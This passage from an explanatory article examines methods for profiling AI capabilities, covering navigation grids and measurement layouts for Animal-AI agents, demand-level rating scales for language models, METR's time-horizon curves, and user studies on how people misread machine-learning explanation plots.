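The irrelevant features barely improved the predictions, which supports the choice of relevant ones. But the drop in error from 33.6% to 20.6% exaggerates how much the features help, because the predictions based on averages were partly random guesses. The agents succeeded 54.7% of the time, so the best prediction from the overall average is success every time, which would be wrong in 45.3% of cases. The reported error for the overall average, 48.0%, is close to the 49.6% expected from guessing success at random 54.7%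 of the time.

Random guessing also understates how well each agent's average success rate predicts its results. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, always predicting success gives 10% errors, while predicting success at random 90% of the time gives 18%. Based on the success rates that Burden and colleagues published for all 68 agents, random guessing would be wrong about 31% of the time on their 69 tasks, while predicting each agent's more common result would be wrong about 22% of the time. The 22% is close to the decision tree's 20.6% error rate, though the sets of tasks differ.

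The mean squared error is a fairer comparison because it uses the probabilities themselves. It fell by about an eighth, from 0.176 to 0.154, when the three relevant features were available. The features therefore carried some information beyond the agent's average, but far less than the error rates suggest.

An algorithm made all of these predictions, and the decision tree could combine three features with the agent's identity, while a grid shows only two. The experiment is evidence that the features are informative, but it didn't test whether people can use the plots.

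Burnell and colleagues also used the tree to fill in blank areas of y.yang's grid. It predicted almost certain success in some and about even chances in others, so they suggest concentrating further tests on the uncertain areas. The blank areas had no results to check these predictions against.

### Whether a grid depends on the choice of tests

Burnell and colleagues argue that grids and capability scores, unlike averages, don't depend on the mix of test cases. This is true for the simplest kind of change to the mix. If the agent in the invented grid passed another 70 tasks with large, near rewards, its success rate would rise from 67% to 90%, but its capability would remain 65%.

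They add the important condition that the tests must cover the grid well enough. If the same agent also failed a single task with a small, far reward, the combination that had no cases, its success rate would fall by only 2 percentage points, but its capability would fall by 11, because the new cell counts as much as any other. Capability is also sensitive to cells with few cases. If the agent had passed both tasks with large, far rewards instead of only one, its capability would have been 75%.

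Most rewards in the competition were between 20 and 35 units from the agent, and none were between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50. Even if the 99 tasks were spread evenly over a five-by-five grid, each cell would have only about four tasks. With four independent tries and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 25 percentage points. A patchy grid like Sparklemotion's could therefore come partly from chance.

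Correlated features would remain a problem even with more tests. Distance and being behind the agent were correlated (0.66), so distant rewards were more often behind it. Some of the apparent effect of distance may therefore come from having to turn around. Suppose an agent reaches 80% of distant rewards in front of it and 20% of those behind it. If three quarters of the distant rewards are behind it, the grid shows 35% success at that distance. If only a quarter are, it shows 65%. The same agent would produce different grids depending on the choice of tests, even with thousands of cases in every cell.

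An analyst can draw separate grids for rewards in front and behind, but 99 tasks are too few to split by many features.

### Inferring several abilities at once

Burden and colleagues developed measurement layouts to handle several features together. A measurement layout is a set of equations that link a task's features to an agent's abilities, biases and chance of success. The analyst writes the equations, and a program finds the abilities that best explain the agent's results.

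The method relies on comparing an agent's results across tasks. An agent that fails to fetch a hidden reward might have forgotten where the reward was, be unable to navigate around a wall, or lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. If it passes other tasks that require memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence is the likely cause.

For the Animal-AI results, Burden and colleagues gave each agent a navigation ability, a visual ability, a left–right bias and a noise level:

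navigation = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

vision = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

chance of success = (1 − noise) × navigation × vision + noise × constant

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when *x* is zero. "Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, ½ for one to the side and 1 for one behind, so a reward behind counts as one and a half times as far away as one in front at the same distance. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right. The constant depends on the agent's average performance.

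Navigation ability has the same units as distance. Burden and colleagues estimated it at 2.5 for Juohmaru. If bias is ignored, the agent has a 50% chance of navigating to a reward 2.5 units in front of it, but only a 22% chance if the reward is the same distance behind. Multiplying navigation by vision means that strength in one can't make up for a complete lack of the other.

The program first treats every value in an ability's range as equally likely, then uses the agent's results to narrow the range. The table gives the program's estimates with their standard deviations.

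| | Juohmaru | Sparklemotion |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation ability (0 to 5.3) | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.40 ± 0.38 |
| Visual ability (0 to 1.9) | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
| Noise level (0 to 1) | 0.26 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |

The agents differ most clearly in navigation on these estimates. Their noise levels are too similar, given the uncertainty, to show that Sparklemotion is less predictable. The results of the 69 tasks also narrowed the estimate of Juohmaru's eyesight only slightly. Its standard deviation fell to 0.44, from the 0.55 it would have if every value from 0 to 1.9 were equally likely.

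The layout missed some patterns visible on the grids. It estimated Sparklemotion's left–right bias at 0.01 ± 0.81, although the agent did much better on one side. Burden and colleagues also acknowledge that the layout didn't fully capture y.yang, whose failures formed a diagonal across the grid. Two abilities can't produce that pattern if, for each one, success becomes less likely as difficulty rises.

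To test predictions, Burden and colleagues left out a random 20% of the tasks, estimated the abilities from the rest and predicted the missing results. They repeated this 15 times. For agents with success rates between about 20% and 70%, predictions based on the layout had a lower mean squared error than predictions based on the agent's average. They were no better for the best and worst agents, whose averages already predict most results. The equations may have contributed to this because, as published, they give even an agent with the highest possible abilities at most an 87% chance of reaching the largest reward, while the best agents passed 99% of the tasks.

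### Testing the layouts on agents with known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams for another test. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on more than 2,000 tasks about object permanence. The other team built a layout and tried to work out what each agent was like without seeing the designs. They described about 75% of the agents correctly.

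The layout worked best for agents with one specific weakness. For example, one invented agent usually passed unless there was lava in the arena. The second team identified this weakness, and predictions from the layout had a mean squared error of 0.067 on new tasks, compared with 0.250 for predictions from the agent's average. Over all 30 agents, the layout predicted better than the average for 21, equally well for four and worse for five.

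Good predictions did not always mean a correct explanation. One agent could solve object-permanence tasks only if they involved cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, but the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. The second team therefore wrongly concluded that the agent struggled with platforms and lacked object permanence. The layout's predictions were still nearly perfect, with an error of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average, but they would probably fail on a cup task with platforms.

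The second team also wrongly concluded that two agents had object permanence. These agents always went to the place where they had last seen the reward, which worked on almost every task. Only a small group of tasks could distinguish this strategy from object permanence, and those results had too little influence on the estimates.

### Layouts for cooperation and language

In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, which tested how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in 51 scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario for 16 social demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels, dropping some that always occurred together and others that went with higher scores instead of lower ones. Dropping labels because of their relationship with the scores departs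 from Burnell and colleagues' advice to choose features by theory.

For most entries, the layout predicted scores better than the entry's average did. Two general-purpose prediction methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, did slightly better with the same labels, but they don't produce a profile of abilities. For some entries, no method predicted scores well, which suggests that the labels left out something important.

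The profiles helped explain the ranking. The top entries stood out most in scenarios with no social demands, and some lower-ranked entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. The organisers had reported that the winner used rules written for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues suggest that other leading entries may also have gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

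Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, fitted a layout to the results of six language models on 19,535 test questions rated for 16 kinds of cognitive demand. The demands were correlated, like the features in the Animal-AI grids, because hard questions tend to require many abilities at once. The researchers merged the 16 demands into eight groups, which makes the estimates more stable but makes it impossible to tell which ability within a group is weak.

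They then simulated 20 models with known abilities to see whether the method could recover them. It recovered each model's relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. Overall ability was harder to recover, because raising all of a model's abilities and lowering the constant in its equation by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The correlation for overall ability was only 0.12 when each model had its own constant, but 0.98 when all the models shared one.

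Prunty and colleagues produced the simulated results with the same equations they used to estimate the abilities. As they point out, the test shows that the method can recover abilities if the equations are right, but not that real language models follow those equations. Burden and colleagues' test was harder in this respect, since some of their invented agents behaved in ways the layout didn't allow for.

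## Curves fitted to language models' benchmark results

To draw curves for a language model across many kinds of question, an analyst needs features that all the questions share. Distance to a reward, for example, describes a navigation task well but doesn't apply to a question about contract law or organic chemistry. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate every question for 18 kinds of demand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses one feature, the time a skilled person needs for the task.

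### Rating questions by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric, or rating guide, for each demand. Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (the question doesn't require this at all) to 5+ (very high), and gives three example questions for each level.

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11) | Attention and search; understanding language; expressing ideas; forming new concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
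| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; formal sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is); volume (how long it takes) |

In a classic psychological test, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

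The list includes atypicality because a model may have memorised a common question, and volume because test designers can make a question harder by adding more of the same. Ten simple sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although they require no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

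The levels are meant to be comparable across demands. As a rule of thumb, nearly everyone can meet a demand at level 1, one person in 10 at level 2, and so on down to one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the levels also correspond roughly to stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. These two descriptions don't match very well, since high school is level 3, which only one person in 100 could meet under the rule of thumb. The spacing of the levels is therefore a matter of judgement, although the curves treat every step as equal.

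Zhou and colleagues chose 20 benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%. They divided these benchmarks into 63 tasks, such as the law and biology sections of a general knowledge test, and removed questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, which left 16,108 questions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rated every question on all 18 rubrics, producing 289,944 ratings.

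### Checking the machine's ratings

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each demand. Three people rated each question separately. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, the group discussed the question until they agreed, and otherwise the majority decided.

They measured agreement with an index called *r*WG:

*r*WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings).

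The agreement score is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It averaged 0.83 among the people before they discussed their ratings, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the decision they reached. Researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. GPT-4o's lowest score was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

These numbers allow for more disagreement than readers may expect. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so they score 0.83, even though an error of one level matters on a scale with only six. Two ratings two levels apart score 0.31. GPT-4o would average 0.86 if it were one level off on four fifths of the questions and exactly right on the rest, or if it were exactly right on four fifths and two levels off on the rest.

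GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, and it helped to grade all the models' answers and to decide which questions to keep. The researchers dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because GPT-4o and a second grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's own answer was correct. The remaining grades seem reliable, since the researchers checked 100 by hand and found that 98 were right. But the filter removed the questions on which GPT-4o's answers were hardest to judge, which may partly explain why GPT-4o was later the easiest model to predict.

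The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues plotted how many of each benchmark's questions fall at each level of each demand. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other abilities, so a low score on it needn't mean poor logical reasoning. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of levels that they can hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

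### Choosing the questions for each curve

A characteristic curve for logical reasoning would ideally use questions that require only logic, but almost no such questions exist. Covering every combination of ratings is also impractical, because 19 features with six levels each give about 600 trillion combinations.

Zhou and colleagues' compromise is the dominant slice. To find the success rate at level 3 of logical reasoning, they use only questions at level 3 for logical reasoning and no higher than level 3 for anything else. In one of their examples, three questions are all at level 2 for identifying relevant information, but their highest demands of any kind are 2, 3 and 5 respectively. Only the first counts towards the curve at level 2, because a model that fails either of the others may have done so due to a different demand.

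For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the curve for knowledge of natural sciences uses 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. It has points only at levels 2 to 5, because no question qualified at level 0 or 1.

The slice limits the other demands but doesn't hold them constant. At level 2 every other demand is at most 2, while at level 5 the others can be anything up to 5. If the other demands tend to rise with the one on the axis, the curve includes their effects too, as a marginal plot does. A model's science curve could fall simply because the harder science questions also require harder logic.

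Demands often rise together in these benchmarks. The demand for forming new concepts, for example, has a correlation above 0.8 with two others. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the slices depend on the correlations in their set of questions, which could make the curves less accurate where few questions are close to pure.

### Fitting the curve and reading off an ability

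The next step is to fit a smooth curve to the success rates at the different levels. Zhou and colleagues use a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near zero in an S shape:

success at level *l* = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*l* − *a*))).

Here *a* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and *s* determines how steeply success falls around that point. Levels with fewer than 100 questions count for less in the fit, and all other levels count equally.

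Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the natural sciences scale, *a*, is 4.3. The model can be expected to fail half of the questions at that level of difficulty. It does better on easier questions and worse on harder ones.

As with capability on the navigation grids, extra copies of existing questions don't change the ability, because every level has equal weight. A smaller collection of 6,179 questions, with many near-duplicates removed, gave almost the same abilities. New level 5 questions that were harder in other ways would still change the curve.

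The fitted 50% point, *a*, could be negative for a weak model, which may fail most questions at every level. Zhou and colleagues avoid negative abilities by defining ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This area is almost equal to *a* if the model nearly always succeeds at level 0, but not otherwise. For example, a curve with *a* = −1 and *s* = 0.5 has an area of 0.95, but the model's success rate at level 0.95 is 27% rather than 50%.

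### The anchor at level 20

Strong models may succeed on more than half of the questions even at level 5. To make sure that the curve eventually falls, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half of the total weight in the fit.

The anchor makes little difference to a model like Llama-3.1-405B in natural sciences, whose curve passes 50% within the tested range and would be close to zero at level 20 anyway. But it can greatly change a flat curve. For example, if a model's success falls evenly from 90% at level 1 to 85% at level 5, a logistic curve fitted to those results alone doesn't reach 50% until about level 20. A least-squares fit that includes the anchor reaches 50% at about level 9. Neither number is good evidence of the model's ability, because no question tested it above level 5, but the second would look like a measurement on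 a chart of abilities.

The published charts run up to 8, so some of the abilities they show are extrapolated. Level 5 is also the least certain part of the data. It combines everything from level 5 upwards, and Zhou and colleagues say their collection has very few good questions there.

This gets worse as models improve. The strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, answered 84% of all the questions correctly. Developers have since released much stronger models, whose curves on the same questions would be flatter and depend more on the anchor. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, so the scale could be extended without changing any of the lower ratings.

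### The radial profile

Each model has 18 curves, and each curve gives one ability. Zhou and colleagues plot a model's abilities on a radial chart with one spoke for each demand. The farther out the model's line crosses a spoke, the higher its ability for that demand.

The profiles show differences that a single average can't. Larger models have more knowledge than smaller ones, including those trained to imitate a larger model. Models that write out a long chain of thought before answering do better at logic, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. More surprisingly, they also do better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this ability. In both model families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest in almost every ability.

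A model's ability, like the navigation agents' capability scores, doesn't show how steeply success falls as the level of the questions rises. Two models with an ability of 4 in logic could succeed on 88% and 62% of level-3 questions if the first had a steep curve (*s* = 2) and the second a shallow one (*s* = 0.5).

### How well the ratings predict success

Forecasting results with the ratings is a good way to test whether they carry useful information. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a second model that predicts whether the first will answer a given question correctly. Their main assessor was a random forest whose only inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability rating.

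They scored the forecasts in two ways. One was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the forecasts were 90% and 60% for two successes, and 70% and 20% for two failures, three of the four success-failure pairs would be in the right order, so AUROC would be 0.75.

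AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would stay the same if the assessor halved all its probabilities. Calibration measures whether the probabilities themselves are right. If they are, the model should succeed on about 70% of the questions with a forecast of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gaps between forecast and success rate, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. An assessor that forecast the model's average success rate for every question would be well calibrated on familiar questions but have an AUROC of only 0.5, so an assessor needs to do well on both measures.

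The comparison included two other assessors. One was a random forest that received the average of the numerical codes for the question's words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that the researchers trained on the full text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | Word codes | Trained language model |
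|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Familiar tasks | Calibration gap | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New tasks | Calibration gap | 2 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| New benchmarks | Calibration gap | 4 points | 11 points | 12 points |

On familiar tasks, 19 ratings were as informative about the order of success as the full text was to a language model. Training the random forest took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. (The ratings themselves also took a lot of computing, but each question needs rating only once.)

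The ratings have the greatest advantage on new benchmarks, where the assessor based on word codes did slightly worse than guessing. Demand levels keep their meaning when the subject changes, whereas a word that signalled a hard question in one benchmark may signal an easy one in the next. Even so, with an AUROC of 0.75, the ratings-based assessor wrongly ordered one in four pairs of a success and a failure. AUROC fell most between familiar tasks and new benchmarks for reasoning models. It fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

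These numbers come from the preprint. The supplement to the *Nature* version describes the same method but gives 0.881 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, compared with 0.882 in the preprint.

### Which ratings do the work

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also test assessors that use fewer ratings or a simpler formula.

| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
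|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random forest, without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Random forest, only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 ratings | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

In the fourth row, three ratings unrelated to any particular ability (how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess) give an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. An assessor can therefore predict fairly well without any information about what a question requires a model to know or work out, so good predictions don't necessarily explain a model's results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks partly measure these extraneous factors. In the third row, the ability and knowledge ratings also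 predict well without these three, so the two groups of ratings carry much of the same information.

Logistic regression adds up the separate effects of the ratings, as a reader might try to do with 19 separate curves. The random forest can also use nonlinear effects and interactions between ratings, which improved the AUROC by about 0.04 on familiar tasks. The improvement was larger for o1 on new benchmarks, where the AUROC was 0.71 for the random forest and 0.61 for the regression.

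Assessors of this kind cannot predict some failures. For example, a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, but both wordings will normally have the same ratings and so get the same forecast.

### Forecasting from the profile alone

A random forest made the best of these forecasts without using the curves or the radial profile. A person who compares a model's profile with the demands of a question has much less information, only one number for each ability, and has to decide how to combine those numbers.

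Zhou and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which an AI system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system exceeds the first, third and fourth demands, but its second ability is two levels too low. They therefore predict that it will fail, and explain the failure by the second ability.

This seems sensible, but it assumes that strength in three abilities can't make up for weakness in the fourth. If each curve has a slope of 1, the chances of meeting each of the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The forecast for the whole question depends on how the reader combines these chances.

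| Rule | Forecast of success |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four chances | 7% |
| Use the lowest chance | 12% |
| Take the geometric mean | 52% |
| Take the ordinary average | 67% |

Given the same abilities and demands, the first two rules predict failure and the last two predict success. A radial chart doesn't show which rule is right.

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues test a formula of this type on the real models. They use a model's abilities to calculate its chance of meeting each of the 18 demands, include the chance of guessing correctly as a 19th number, and take a mean. The AUROC was 0.74 with either the geometric mean or the ordinary average, and 0.76 with a mean between the two. They don't report results for using the lowest chance, which is the rule their four-ability example implies. Calibration was much worse than the random forest's, with average gaps of 11 to 21 percentage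 points.

A simple calculation can extract some of the profile's information about individual questions. But a person would have to do it in their head for 18 spokes, and the formula's probability is typically off by 10 points or more. The supplement gives only one set of results for the formula, without separate results for new tasks or benchmarks.

### Success against the time a person needs

The volume rating in the demand-level method is a logarithm of the time that a competent person needs for a question. METR's method puts that feature alone on the axis. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

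success on a task that takes a person time *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of the time changes the log-odds of success by the same amount. *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The curve crosses one half at *h*, just as a curve on a demand scale crosses one half at the model's ability.

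A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since a model may finish much faster or slower than a person. Nor does it mean that the model can be trusted with four-hour tasks. The exponent *b* determines how much shorter a task has to be before the model becomes reliable. Here are two invented models with the same horizon:

| Time a person needs | Steep curve (*b* = 1) | Shallow curve (*b* = 0.5) |
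|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Someone who needs 80% reliability can give the first model tasks of up to an hour, but the second only tasks of up to 15 minutes.

METR's best-known chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. It shows the trend across models and leaves out the curves for individual models.

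### The trend in time horizons

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A leading model's horizon is hard to measure precisely. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long these take humans instead of measuring it. The model had also come close to the top of the test. As with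 the shortage of questions at level 5, an analyst can't locate the point where success falls to half without enough tasks beyond it. METR's new tasks are partly a response to this problem.

The trend can still be useful for forecasting. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra extended the trend and predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is quite close to the original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks since January, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. The best model's horizon is also much easier to predict than whether a model will complete a particular task.

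### Errors in the time axis

METR's plot places each task by the average time of the people who completed it, and the analysis treats this measurement as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

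The trend is more robust than the horizons because an error that affects all tasks equally largely cancels out. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, and the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks. Their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, so the horizons of the newest models would be too low and the true trend faster than the reported one. This couldn't be tested with the available data.

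METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, while the next tenfold increase would require a much larger improvement. Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so that readers can see how well time corresponds to difficulty.

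### What human time leaves out

A more basic objection is that two tasks can take a person equally long and still be very different for a model. Fixing a bug and choosing a research question may each take a day, but the bug fix has a clear goal and a test that shows whether it worked, while the choice of question has neither.

A plot against time alone would average over the difference between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks. If a set of eight-hour tasks were split evenly between the two, and a model succeeded on 80% of the checkable tasks and 20% of the open-ended ones, its success rate at eight hours would be 50%, so its horizon would be eight hours. That figure would be far too low for the checkable tasks and far too high for the open-ended ones, and it would change if METR changed the mix.

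The way developers train models gives good reason to expect such a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), developers have improved coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. This method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

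Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the benchmark behind the chart measures software engineering tasks, while people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if the curve for software also holds for other work.

One of the METR paper's authors has defended its central findings against critics of the method, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR has since tested their objection by including tasks that depend on judgement in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised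 by the results.

These results support the objection but don't undermine the trend for software. They suggest that a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how a model will do on a long task that depends on judgement. An analyst could rate tasks by how well defined they are and draw a separate curve for each level, but that would require many more long, open-ended tasks, which are slow to create and have to be scored by people.

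## Experiments on whether people read these plots correctly

People can misread even an accurate plot of the right features. Researchers have tested how well people read plots from models that predict disease risk, credit decisions and house prices. Participants saw decision surfaces, individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and shape plots, rather than the characteristic grids and radial profiles that evaluators draw for AI agents and language models.

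### What a plot shows and what it leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?*, asked 200 people in the UK to judge statements about a model. The model used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

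- A decision surface is a chart of two features, coloured by the model's prediction. It describes one person and keeps that person's other features the same, so it is like an ICE curve for two features.
- A feature importance chart has a bar for each feature, showing how much the model relies on it overall.
- A counterfactual is a sentence that gives the smallest change that would alter one person's prediction.
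- The model's structure is the tree itself, or the equation with a table of its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement they could check against it and one they couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement about a decision surface was that raising a person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would move them from low risk to high risk. A reader can check this by finding that point on the chart. Another was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in the person's result. A reader can't tell this from the chart, because the researchers picked its two features at random from those the model used.

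| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. All are below the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. Participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times in eight on average, although it was the right answer four times.

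This reluctance to choose "cannot infer" also affects the other column. Someone who never chose it and guessed between "true" and "false" would be right about half the time on statements that the explanation could settle. People did barely better than that with counterfactuals and model structures, but they scored 85% with decision surfaces, so most of them could read the chart.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 72 for statements about what the explanations showed and 67 for statements about what they left out, while average accuracy was 64% for the first kind and about 28% for the second. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly on the first kind of statement, but tended to be less confident on the second. This reversal was statistically clear for feature importance and model structure, but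 not for decision surfaces.

### Why clear plots are over-read

Participants found decision surfaces the easiest of the four to understand, rating them 2.3 points higher than model structures on a seven-point scale. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. They suggest that confirmation bias contributes, because people who see a feature change the prediction assume it is the most important one. A decision surface encourages this assumption by showing two features in detail and nothing about the other five. Readers who have easily answered one question from the chart also have no warning that they can't answer the next one from it.

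The best evidence for this conclusion is the comparison with counterfactuals. In the decision tree group, both explanations came with the same unanswerable statement about BMI and glucose, so the statement's wording can't explain a difference between them. Across both groups, 39% of people recognised the limits of the counterfactual, compared with about 24% for the decision surface.

Evidence is weaker for a general link between how easy an explanation is to understand and how much people over-read it. People rated the model's structure the hardest explanation to understand, yet they recognised its limits only about 27% of the time, not significantly different from the rate for decision surfaces. The study also compared only four explanations, and some of the differences may come from the particular statements that went with them.

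Participants who scored higher on understanding what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what the explanations left out. More education was associated with slightly better scores on both. Graph literacy had no clear relationship with recognising the explanations' limits.

### What people read into ICE curves

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found the same problem with ICE curves. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, asking them to explain their reasoning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The curves showed how the score of one applicant, Alex, would change as each feature varied.

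All nine participants correctly read from the curves whether raising a feature would raise or lower Alex's score. But all of them also tried to work out which features had mattered most to the current score, usually from the slope or shape of the curves. One said the applicant's on-time payment rate had affected the result the most because it had the steepest curve.

The rent model from earlier, 3*a* + *b*, shows why this doesn't follow. Its curve for bedrooms is three times as steep as its curve for bathrooms. But suppose a flat has one bedroom, which is the average in the records, and three bathrooms, which is one more than average. The model outputs 6 for this flat, compared with an average of 5, and the whole difference comes from the bathrooms. The slope of a curve shows how much the output would change if the feature changed, which is different from how much the feature's present value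 has contributed.

The participants also assumed that Alex's curves applied to other applicants. That is safe only if the features don't interact, and one person's curves can't show whether they do. Participants also added up the changes from several curves to work out how Alex could reach a score of 50. The study counts this as a question that can be answered from ICE curves, but the sum, too, is right only if the features don't interact.

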